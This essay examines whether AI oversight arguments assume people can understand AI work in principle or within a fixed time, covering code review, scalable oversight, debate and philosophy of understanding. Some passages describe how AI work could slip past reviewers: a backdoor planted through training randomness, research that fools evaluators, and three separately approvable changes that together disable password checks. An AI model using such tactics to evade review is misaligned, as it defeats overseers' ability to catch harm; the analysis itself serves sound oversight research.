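# Understandable in principle or in the time available: human comprehension in AI safety arguments

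## What is the difference between understanding in principle and understanding in the time available?

Many arguments for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on human comprehension. In these arguments, a person reads an AI system's work and rejects what is bad, looks inside the system to find out what it is computing, or judges a dispute between two systems. The person must be able to understand or check what they are given, and "able" can mean two things. An *in-principle claim* is that a person could do it given some finite but unstated amount of time and help. A *budgeted claim* is that a stated kind of person can do it within a stated time, with stated help and a stated error rate. It is easy to argue for an in-principle claim and then rely on a budgeted one.

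The size of the gap can be seen roughly in a compiler that AI agents wrote in early 2026, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes using 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude model to write it. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build a bootable kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

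AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an older study from a vendor of review tools, reports that reviewers find far fewer defects per line when they take on more than 200 lines at a time, and recommends a limit of 200 to 400. At 400 lines a sitting, the compiler would take 250 sittings to read, which is a year at one sitting per working day, or four months at three. Suppose a reviewer has to approve it by tonight. Perhaps she could understand any single function in it, and the whole program if she had the year, but she can't understand the whole program by tonight.

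### Understanding, checking and trusting

Part of the confusion comes from treating understanding, checking and trusting as the same thing. *Understanding* something means grasping why it is the way it is, well enough to predict what would change if its parts changed. *Checking* it means reaching a correct verdict on whether it is right. *Trusting* it means relying on it, for whatever reason. A person can do any one of these without doing the others.

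Programmers often ship bugs in code they understand. A programmer can explain every design choice and predict the effect of any edit, and still not judge correctly whether the whole program works, because she hasn't found the case where it fails. Experienced programmers don't trust their own code even when they understand it this well.

Carlini's test set-up checked the new compiler without requiring anyone to understand how it worked. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a long-established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the resulting kernel broke, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had compiled. The result covers only the cases tested, which is why Carlini did not trust the compiler even though it passed 99% of most test suites. He warned that passing tests tempts people to think the work is finished, when it seldom is.

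The users of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, are an example of trust without either of the others. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, as estimating that a small team would need a full year to rewrite its 535,496 lines in another language. Claude did the rewrite instead. On 5 May 2026, according to heise's *AI Porting*, Sumner was still telling people that the new code would very probably be thrown away. On 14 May the project merged it, a million lines across 2,188 files. Reading that much code at 400 lines a sitting would take 2,500 sittings. Willison (2026) credits the project's assurance to adversarial code review and a test suite with a million assertions, which are automatic comparisons between what a program does and what it should do. From 17 June, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code ran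 on the new version, and barely any of its users noticed, though they were relying on a million lines they had neither read nor tested.

Reviewers seem to be moving from understanding towards checking under the same pressure. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) had 239 respondents rank eight review activities by the time they spend on them, once for code changes written by people and once for changes written by AI. Running the code to see what it does ranked about one place higher, on average, for the AI-written changes. This is sensible, but reviewers may also be forced into it. They used to be able to ask the author about a change they didn't understand, but the author of an AI-written change may not understand it either. An engineer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that when he asks why something is the way it is, the author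 replies that the AI did it and they left it like that.

### Two claims that sound alike

Write U(x, t) for "a competent person can understand item x within time t". The two claims are then:

- For every item there is some time in which a person could understand it: ∀x ∃t U(x, t).
- There is a fixed time in which a person can understand every item: ∃t ∀x U(x, t).

The two claims differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", but in the first the time may depend on the item, and in the second the same time must work for every item. Suppose a reader who takes a minute per page has an endless shelf of manuals, in which the first has one page, the second has two, and so on. The first claim is true of this shelf, because she can read manual n in n minutes. The second is false, because for any limit of t minutes, manual t + 1 takes longer.

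The inference does work in the other direction. If an hour is enough for every manual, then each manual has a time that is enough for it. Negative results therefore carry over to practice. If no amount of time would let a person understand a system, then a day won't either. But showing that a person would understand it eventually doesn't establish whether a day is enough.

Real shelves are finite, and on a finite shelf the first claim does imply the second, because the time needed to read the slowest manual is enough for any of the others. Anyone making a budgeted claim therefore has to give the number. "There is some fixed t" is true of any finite set of programs that people could eventually understand, but that t may be a year when the decision is due tonight. The longest reading time also keeps rising as models improve. Earlier models in the same Claude series could barely produce a working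 compiler, and the one just before Carlini's experiment produced a compiler that could not handle any large real project. A t that covered everything those models could write would be too short for what came next.

Even if t is short and accurately estimated for each item, the total can exceed the time available. Ten thousand code changes that take an hour each would take one person about five years of full-time work. An engineer quoted in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that manually reviewing an AI-assisted implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, a single reviewer paired with a single busy AI system falls behind on the first day, however easy each change is to follow. Programmers make the same complaint in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), though without giving a ratio. One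 observes that teams have no more reviewers or attention than before, and another expects human review to become "performative" wherever teams don't add an automated first pass.

People still make in-principle claims about AI. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks. Its strong form holds that people could understand even future, generally intelligent systems, given enough time and aids such as concise explanations and memory devices. If the principle is true, the explanations exist, but we still wouldn't know how long it would take one person to find an explanation and another to read it.

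### Opacity to a person at a time

Philosophers of science encountered this problem with computer simulations well before the current generation of AI. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) replied to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. As part of his reply, he defined opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at t. In a mathematical proof, for instance, these elements are the steps that X regards as part of the justification. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

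On the first definition, something is opaque or transparent only to a particular person at a particular time. The compiler is opaque to the reviewer tonight but might not be in a year. Humphreys's t is a date and a time budget is a duration, but a deadline lets us convert one into the other.

The second definition is harder to interpret. Humphreys applies it to most processes in computational science, because most simulations run computations too fast and too intricate for any person or team to reproduce or understand "in practice". Yet someone who lived forever could work through those computations by hand, one at a time. So the "nature of X" must include how fast X works and how long X lives, and for many simulations at least, essential opacity means that no human has enough time to work through the computations. Humphreys would probably not object to this reading, since he dismisses as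 a "philosophical fantasy" another philosopher's suggestion that one could in principle work out everything in a simulation without a computer.

Humphreys's best argument for taking practice seriously concerns prediction. A deduction is valid however long it takes, but a prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that runs slower than the weather is useless for forecasting. Approval also has to come in time. A reviewer who finds a flaw in a compiler a year after it shipped has done good analysis, but she has not overseen its release. Humphreys still accepts in-principle arguments for showing that some kinds of knowledge are impossible. Anything impossible in principle is also impossible in practice, though the same inference fails for possibility.

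Later writers have applied the distinction to machine learning. Beisbart and Räz, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), say that humans cannot follow a neural network's computations "within reasonable time". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates opacity in practice, where a model has too many weights and connections for anyone to go through, from opacity in principle, where no user or developer is in a position to understand the system at all. It finds both in virtually every system trained on large datasets. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys came to describe neural networks as "representationally" opaque, in that the quantities inside them may have no clear meaning for the scientists who use them. It isn't obvious that more time would solve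 this problem, so a lack of time may not be the only obstacle to understanding.

### What a complexity class measures

Computer scientists have a mature theory of how much time and other resources it takes to answer a question, and people who design methods of AI oversight have borrowed its vocabulary. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) makes the philosophical case for the theory. In one example, Aaronson takes the largest prime known when he wrote, 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the next prime after it" picks out exactly one number, and it is easy to write a program guaranteed to print that number's digits eventually, but nobody would call it a known prime. Aaronson explains that we have a fast method for getting from the expression 2^43,112,609 − 1 to its digits, but no comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. On this view, when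 people say they know something, they imply that they can work it out in a reasonable amount of time.

Complexity theory defines "fast" by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while trying every string of n binary digits takes 2^n. The class *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The class *NP* contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. Complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ, which would mean that finding a solution can be far harder than checking one. *NP-complete*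 problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield a method for all problems in NP. This matters for oversight because a weak judge might be able to check what a strong machine has found, provided the machine supplies a solution that can be checked quickly.

*PSPACE* is a larger class. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes. A typical example is working out which player can force a win in a two-player game of limited length. Going through every line of play takes an enormous time, but the computer needs to store only the line it is exploring.

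An *oracle query* is a step in which an algorithm sends a question to a box and gets the answer back. The theory counts this as one step, whatever happens inside the box. When the box stands for a person, the step count doesn't include her time, whether she takes ten seconds or a week to answer.

None of these classes measures effort. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking n^10000 steps is in practice far worse than one taking 1.00000001^n, although the first is polynomial and the second exponential. The polynomial one needs a number of steps more than 3,000 digits long for an input of length 2, while the exponential one needs only about 22,000 steps for an input of length one billion. His defence is that such cases are rare and that polynomial algorithms have mostly turned out to be the practical ones. There are also exceptions in the other direction. Vardi (2010) pointed out that industrial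 programs routinely solved instances of satisfiability, the textbook NP-complete problem, with over a million variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and the instances engineers meet are often easier.

The mismatch is greater when the solver is a person. Evan Hubinger's 2020 forum post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks methods of AI oversight by the complexity classes they can reach, assuming that the human can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it. A commenter on the post explained why this assumption is wrong if taken literally. The commenter can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. For example, the three clauses "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C" are all satisfied when A is true, B is false and C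 is true, whereas a trillion multiplications at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. The commenter describes complexity classes as imposing "scaling limits" and humans as having "resource limits". In a footnote, Aaronson similarly wonders whether people can solve every problem in P efficiently, and whether it is fair to allow them pencil and paper but not a computer.

Hubinger replied in that discussion that the proofs are something like analogies that help show how powerful each method is in theory. That is a fair use of them. Aaronson likes the distinction between polynomial and exponential because it ignores small quantitative gaps, which depend too much on the details of technology, but still captures differences that the distinction between finite and infinite misses. But the reviewer's difficulty is a small quantitative gap. A year of working days is about 250 times as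 long as one working day, and a factor of 250 never moves a problem from one complexity class to another.

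## Where do arguments for human oversight change the amount of time they assume?

The change usually happens when a writer describes a person who can understand or check something, and a page later relies on a person who does it quickly, does it for everything, or knows where to look. Each description is reasonable by itself, but they assume different amounts of time, and nobody has argued for the change. Nobody explicitly infers that because each item can be understood or checked in some amount of time, one amount of time is enough for every item.

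Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe, made a similar complaint in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a written dialogue with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He thinks optimists describe future AI so abstractly that its properties can shift to suit the question. They picture an AI that "just helps humans" handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. The time assumed in "a human can check it" can shift in the same way. Someone may assume a team working for a decade when considering whether checking is possible, but one person working for ten minutes when considering how much effort it takes.

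Yudkowsky's own example also doesn't say how long the checking would take. In a discussion with Shah about nanotechnology, he imagined megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and said that no human could possibly check what they were all for. A megabyte of English is about 170,000 words, which takes about twelve hours to read, so the obstacle must be working out what the atoms will do.

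Five changes of this kind come up in arguments for oversight:

- from some amount of time to a fixed amount;
- from one item to the whole stream of items;
- from growth rates to hours;
- from an explanation existing to someone finding it;
- from following each step to grasping the whole.

### From unlimited reflection to a quick look

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, uses the term "amplified oversight" for what most of the field calls *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided. It sets its standard for oversight by imagining a person with no time limit. For any one input and output, the feedback should be as good as a human could give if they "understood all of the reasons" behind the output and had "unlimited ability to reflect" on the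 decision.

No such human exists, as they acknowledge, but they use the standard to measure methods. The amount of time they assume changes in their example of how a method might meet it. In the example, an AI has drafted a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI, trained to find flaws, points to a few lines, and a human "quickly" judges whether they are a flaw. At three minutes a page, reading 3,000 pages would take 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work, while judging a few lines might take ten minutes.

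Ten minutes is enough if those lines contain the whole flaw, such as a penalty set at ten times the agreed sum. But if the second AI reports that nothing in the contract obliges the supplier to return the deposit, the lawyer must search the other pages herself or take its word. She has a similar problem if it reports no flaws, because she has to decide whether to sign the whole contract, and a few lines can't show her that all of it is good.

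To get from the unlimited human to the quick one, the argument must also assume that whenever the unlimited human would object, the second AI finds an objection the real human can confirm in the time she has. Shah and colleagues treat this as unsettled. They say that their preferred method, a debate in which two copies of an AI attack each other's answers before a human judge, fails if an honest debater can't efficiently counter bad-faith arguments. They also say that human judges have limited patience and attention, and that some of an AI's reasons may be impossible to put into a few words, which would leave nothing brief to show the lawyer.

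### From one item to the whole stream

Even if the method works, that standard covers only a single input and output. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that careful oversight of very powerful models will cost too much to apply to every action in training, let alone once the models are in use, so they plan to give most of the work to cheaper AI judges.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic asks whether developers have yet encountered the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. "Not really", he answers, because people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. Some records of a model's work are long enough that reviewers want another model's help, but he attributes this to the model "doing a lot of stuff", not to the work being fundamentally beyond human oversight.

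This distinction is right for Hubinger's purpose. He wants to know whether developers can still get ground truth, meaning verdicts reliable enough to show whether a fault is real and whether a fix has worked. Reliable verdicts on a sample can be enough for that, but they don't show that anyone is overseeing the rest. In a program as long as Carlini's compiler, a fault in code nobody has read does as much damage as one too subtle for anyone to see.

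In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024), Buck Shlegeris writes that he thinks the main problem for scalable oversight is the limited time reviewers have for each action. He considers it more typical that humans could eventually understand any particular action, but only after a prohibitive amount of work, than that no human could understand it, which is how people usually introduce the subject. A project with many actions to oversee has to limit the time spent on each, and that limit determines how subtle a bad action must be for reviewers to miss it. With 100,000 hours of reviewers' time and a million actions, each action gets six minutes. Shlegeris doesn't expect the first transformative models to be much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that they could do something dangerous that reviewers would miss in the time budgeted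 for one action, but implausible that they could do something dangerous that reviewers would miss even after spending the project's entire budget on it.

Shlegeris also separates throughput from latency. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't pay for enough verdicts, and latency is too high when the verdicts arrive too late. Hiring more reviewers increases throughput but may not reduce latency, because each review still takes just as long when the reviewers work on different actions.

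The total time needed for review depends heavily on the time per item. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, was delighted that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, had needed only about 300,000 training episodes. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) says people could have labelled every one by hand. At a minute each, that would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. But Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and he allows about twelve hours to review a research paper. At that rate, 300,000 items would take 1,800 working years.

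### From growth rates to hours

Leike's plan depends on the claim that evaluating work is easier than generating it. He cites most computer scientists' belief that P and NP differ, then gives examples from sports, smartphones, staff appraisals and academic papers. The difference between P and NP concerns how quickly computing time grows with the size of a problem, while the other examples concern how much effort particular people spend.

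The growth rates lend the other examples little support, because checking a solution in NP is quick by definition, and whether judging an alignment proposal is similarly quick is what is disputed. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts.

Shah and colleagues also change the amount of time they assume, in two consecutive sentences. They first say that, in theory, debate can settle any question in PSPACE with a judge that runs in polynomial time, a result discussed in a later section. They then say that this allows a *human* judge to evaluate the arguments. If the contract has a million words, a judge who spends one second on each word needs 278 hours, while a judge who spends one second on each pair of words needs nearly 16,000 years. Both run in polynomial time. Shah and colleagues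 do call for more work to fit the theory to real humans.

Leike also estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes twelve (four reviews of three hours each). In the conference's experiment, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is close to a budgeted claim, since Leike specifies who is checking and for how long, and gives something like an error rate.

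But agreement doesn't show that the committees were accurate, because both can miss the same mistake. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would also agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections, so 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Leike concludes only that evaluation is easier than generation for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. Finding out how accurately people judge AI work in a limited time requires experiments, which a later section covers.

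Other versions of the claim don't state how many hours verification takes. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Paul Christiano, who devised several methods of scalable oversight, responded to Yudkowsky's view that humans couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a site like Instagram, whose code takes a team many years to write, though anyone can quickly verify that the site works properly. Whether they can depends on what "properly" covers, because a visitor can see within a minute that photographs load but won't see a security flaw that leaks passwords.

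### From a flaw existing to someone finding it

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong about this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), he considers the things in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator and flip-flops. He says that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find problems that made his life worse and that he would have paid to have fixed. He bought it anyway because he didn't know what to look for. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get bad research for the same reason.

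Many flaws of this sort would be easy to understand once somebody pointed them out, but the buyer may not find them in the time he spends choosing a keyboard. Even knowing for certain that something is wrong may not help much. In an example from the discussion under Wentworth's post, 100 workers build a product that works only if all of them do their jobs correctly. When it fails, the worker who made one connector can't tell whether his part caused the failure, because isolating the fault would be a large and expensive project of its own.

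A commenter there restated the dispute in terms of resources. With enough resources, R, anyone could find ways to improve almost any product, but a buyer has only r, which is far smaller. Everyone can agree that some R exists, and the question is how large it is. In these terms, Christiano and Wentworth are partly making different comparisons. Christiano compares the effort of checking with the effort of making, while Wentworth compares it with the effort the checker has available. If something takes 1,000 hours to make and ten hours to check, checking is a hundred times easier, but a buyer with ten minutes will still probably miss the flaw.

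Stating how many hours each argument assumes wouldn't end the disagreement. Wentworth also thinks that people often don't understand what they want, and more time with the refrigerator may not help. The time needed to check something also depends on who made it. A commenter on an earlier version of Leike's plan, in *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, objects that choosing research because it looks promising to a human reviewer also favors research that fools the reviewer.

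Leike accepts part of this. He says work built to deceive may be a lot harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the randomness used in a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. The method can be explained in one sentence, but an evaluator who has never heard of it could read the training code carefully and still approve it. If the evaluator also can't safely run the code, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw, in which case checking would take more work than generating. His figure of twelve hours comes from reviewing papers by human academics, so it may be far too low for work by an AI that has learned to get past reviewers.

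### From following each step to grasping the whole

Shlegeris wrote that humans would eventually understand any particular action. A commenter asked what that could mean, and what there is to understand about a maze-solving AI's left turn apart from the whole route. Studying the turn alone wouldn't reveal the route, no matter how much time a person had.

One reply was that a code change is a better example. To judge it, a reviewer would need to understand some of the surrounding code, the tests the AI had added and the purpose of the change, and could read the full record of the AI's work if necessary. Another reply was that with a maze, it's enough to judge where the AI ends up and how fast it got there. Both replies are sensible, but neither defends the original claim as stated. A reviewer who reads the full record spends time on far more than one action. Someone who looks only at where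 the AI came out has checked the result without understanding the route, which is fine for a maze because the individual turns don't matter.

In other work, the harm may come from a combination of changes. Suppose an AI agent makes three changes to a company's software over a month. The first adds a debugging mode that skips the password check, for use on developers' own machines. The second moves the settings for every machine into one shared file. The third turns debugging on in that file, with a note about a bug that a developer is trying to trace. Three reviewers, each with ten minutes to check one change, could reasonably approve all three, and anyone could then log in on any machine without a password.

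Reviewing the changes together takes much longer than reviewing them one by one. At ten minutes each, a thousand changes take 167 hours to review. They form 499,500 pairs, and spending just one minute on each pair would take about four working years. Even that might miss this fault, which needs all three changes. In practice, reviewers rely on knowing the system well enough to guess which changes might interact, rather than comparing every pair. They therefore need the kind of understanding that approving each step was supposed to make unnecessary.

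### When an in-principle premise is enough

Imagining an overseer with no limits is a fair way to answer the claim that no overseer, however capable, could make AI safe. Shah did this in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), in the open discussion that followed his dialogue with Yudkowsky. He had argued that with infinite oversight capacity, people could understand everything about an AI system and re-engineer it to be safe. He explained that he obviously didn't expect this to happen, and that it was an "intuition pump", a thought experiment meant to show that a powerful enough oversight process would solve the problem.

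Another participant doubted even that, because a person could know everything about the AI and still not understand what she herself wanted. Shah considered this the user's problem, not part of alignment. But he conceded that overseers who knew the exact program might fail to predict what it would do over a long run. Both distinguished the unlimited overseer from a real one.

Yudkowsky also states how much time he assumes. In the list of dangers that Christiano was answering, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties is impossible in principle. He says human science could overcome them with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and a textbook from a century in the future might let people build a safe superintelligence in six months. But he denies that people will manage it in the time they have, on the first attempt where failure would be fatal, so showing that the problem has a solution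 does not answer his argument.

An argument goes wrong when it shows only that people could understand something in principle, but its conclusion needs someone to understand it by a deadline. It is fine to measure methods against a human who has unlimited time to reflect, but it would be wrong to approve a system because such a human would have caught its faults if the actual reviewer had ten minutes. Likewise, Hubinger's observation supports the claim that developers could get a reliable verdict on a worrying transcript, but not the claim that someone will read the transcript before the model acts on it.

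Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of the opposite error: sliding from pessimism about solving problems easily to pessimism about solving them at all. Even if an objection rules out one way of using interpretability tools, which researchers use to look inside neural networks, later researchers might find a better way. Christiano says that Yudkowsky readily imagines future AI systems finding some way to cause trouble, but doesn't as readily imagine future researchers finding solutions. This complaint is fair against anyone who concludes that no solution exists. But the claim that later researchers will find a way also leaves out a date, and Yudkowsky already accepts that they would if they had a century. Hubinger, who wants AI systems to do most of this research, warns that they could take a while to solve the problems, and that developers in a race might not have that long.

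## Could a person understand anything at all, given unlimited time?

Shah's thought experiment assumed that overseers with infinite capacity could understand everything about an AI system. This is the most general form of the in-principle claim, and philosophers disagree about whether it is true. David Deutsch, a physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks people can understand anything that has an explanation. Colin McGinn, a philosopher of mind, thinks there are some truths we can never understand.

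### People as universal explainers

Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suspects that science may reach the limits of what human brains can understand. Rees, quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, compares us to a monkey that can't comprehend Darwinism. He thinks we might reach these limits first with very complex systems, such as our own brains.

The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to Rees about limits on human understanding, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If Rees means a limit of speed and memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. If he means a limit that no extra speed or memory would remove, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained. Deutsch compares the idea of a realm that only superhumans could explain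 with the myth of Persephone.

The first half of this reply relies on the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program any other computer can run, provided it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, since each step only requires reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch concludes that "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity", and that people can add to both.

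He treats specialised parts of the brain in the same way. Suppose some people lack the part that produces mathematical insight. That part works by sending signals and adjusting chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals and adjustments could replace it. On this view, the claim that a person could understand something also covers people with such a device in their brains.

It also includes a person with a different education. Patel asked whether the 21 to 24% of Americans at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey, who can't do things like total a bank deposit slip, could understand quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, though they might first have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture. He also mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of it, but never will because he'll never want it enough to learn it. This is a reasonable use of "could",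 but it doesn't help someone who has to sign a contract in Mandarin by Friday. Deutsch acknowledges that time can be a limit. He says we couldn't solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, in the age of the universe.

### Following the steps without understanding them

A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules for matching one batch to another. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he produces answers that convince people outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle concludes that programming a computer could never produce real understanding. That conclusion is contentious,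 but the objection to Deutsch depends only on the premise that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, although he carries out every step. He still wouldn't understand it if he worked faster or had more paper.

A participant in the forum discussion made a similar point about the Ackermann function, a simple rule whose values grow enormously. A person with infinite time and an infinite notebook could probably compute its value for the inputs 5 and 5, but might still be unable to make any sense of the answer.

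Another participant replied that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding. This is correct, because he separately addresses the possibility that automation can't make up for what we lack. But it means the theory of computation supports only the first half of his reply to Rees.

Deutsch has a different argument for the second half. Patel asked him whether he had a strong reason, in principle, to reject claims that some problems are insoluble. Deutsch said no, but argued that each such claim is a bad explanation. He said one could just as well claim that a robot reciting a fixed script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. In his view, anyone who says something is impossible should explain why, as mathematicians did when they proved some propositions undecidable.

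That is a good reason not to give up on a problem just because it is baffling. But it doesn't show that people can understand everything, because a limit could exist even if nobody has a good argument for it. As a participant in the discussion pointed out, if humans can't think of something, the most we can do is notice that we are confused.

### Memory, lifespan and tools

Strictly speaking, a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which people don't have. A defender of Deutsch replied in the discussion that people can create more memory whenever they need it. This is a good answer for storage, since a person can always buy more paper, but they also have to read what they have stored. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for fifty years gets through 1.5 billion words. An explanation ten times as long is still finite, so the in-principle claim still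 holds, but reading it would take ten such careers.

Ten people could divide the reading between them, but then it is less clear who understands the explanation. A similar question comes up with a pencil. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I", and one participant objected that the understanding must then belong to the person and pencil together. This hardly matters for Einstein, because the important results end up back in his head, where he can reason further with them. The participant contrasted this with a kindergarten child who learns to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic with no idea why he is doing it. If the child forgot a rule, he couldn't work it out again, and he might not even notice it was gone.

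In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) accept that a group can understand something. They say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Group understanding is enough for many purposes, but a group can have all the facts without anyone drawing the conclusion. Suppose one engineer knows that a valve jams above 80 degrees, and a colleague knows that the pipe beside it reaches 90. Between them they know enough to predict the failure, but neither expects it until they talk. So when someone claims that "people" can understand a system, it matters whether one person has to combine the facts, because that person's time may then limit what can be understood.

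### Truths closed to human minds

*Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. This limit doesn't depend on speed or memory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

He illustrates this with what he calls a Humean mind, after the philosopher David Hume. Such a mind can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could notice that a gas's pressure is linked to its temperature and wonder why. But it could never find out, because the answer involves molecules, which it can't perceive and so can't conceive of.

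McGinn thinks humans are in this position with respect to consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain, P, must explain how the brain produces conscious experience, and he argues by elimination that we can't discover it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. If we examine the brain instead, we find things arranged in space, and he thinks no spatial property could explain an experience. Nor can we infer P from what we observe in the brain, as scientists inferred molecules from what they could see, because explaining physical observations requires only more physical concepts. The obstacle is "not the size of the problem but its type", so our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail to discover P if they formed concepts as we do.

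Deutsch's comparison of such limits to belief in the supernatural doesn't fit McGinn. He insists that P is an ordinary natural property, and he allows that a very different sort of mind might find the explanation easy. He also tries to explain why the limit exists, as Deutsch asks.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn confuses two senses of "understanding": having an accurate and coherent theory of something, and finding a theory intuitive. Physicists can describe subatomic particles accurately while finding it baffling that a particle could be in two places at once. Likewise, we might be able to discover the true theory of consciousness and write it down even if it never made intuitive sense to us.

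This is a good reply to the passages Vlerick and Boudry quote from McGinn's later work, in which he appeals to how the problem makes the head spin. It is less effective against his argument by elimination, which is about how we could ever arrive at the right concept. Vlerick and Boudry also say they haven't shown that the human mind is open to everything.

### Walls and swamps

Boudry and colleagues also argue that whether people are closed to something depends on whether we mean brains alone or brains aided by tools. Scientists use instruments to detect ultraviolet light, which nobody can see, and use mathematics and computers to model the climate, which nobody can do in their head. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited 40,000 years ago and reported that human brains, having evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, could never understand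 curved spacetime. The aliens would have been wrong, even though our brains have changed little since then.

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us any closer to solving it. It is hard to see how anyone could show this even if the mystery were permanent, so failing to show it isn't much evidence that people will solve the mystery. Boudry and colleagues accept that they can't rule out limits, but they expect any limit to be gradual, with each advance taking more effort than the last and progress never becoming impossible.

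For someone with a deadline, material that takes too long to understand can be as bad as material that is impossible to understand. Even if everything is understandable in principle, the amount a person can understand in a year may keep falling.

Intuition also saves time. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners in quantum mechanics have to calculate carefully to get even trivial results, while experts can often tell that a conclusion is wrong before they can say why. Like the beginners, a reviewer who had an accurate theory of an AI system but no intuition for it might reach the right verdict, but slowly.

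### An air conditioner in the tenth century

Some AI safety writers worry about a gap in understanding that need not be permanent. In the Arbital entry *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. For example, a novice can't imagine every strategy a strong chess program might use, though he knows it won't knock over the board. Uncontainability is *strong* when the agent uses facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if we saw it in advance.

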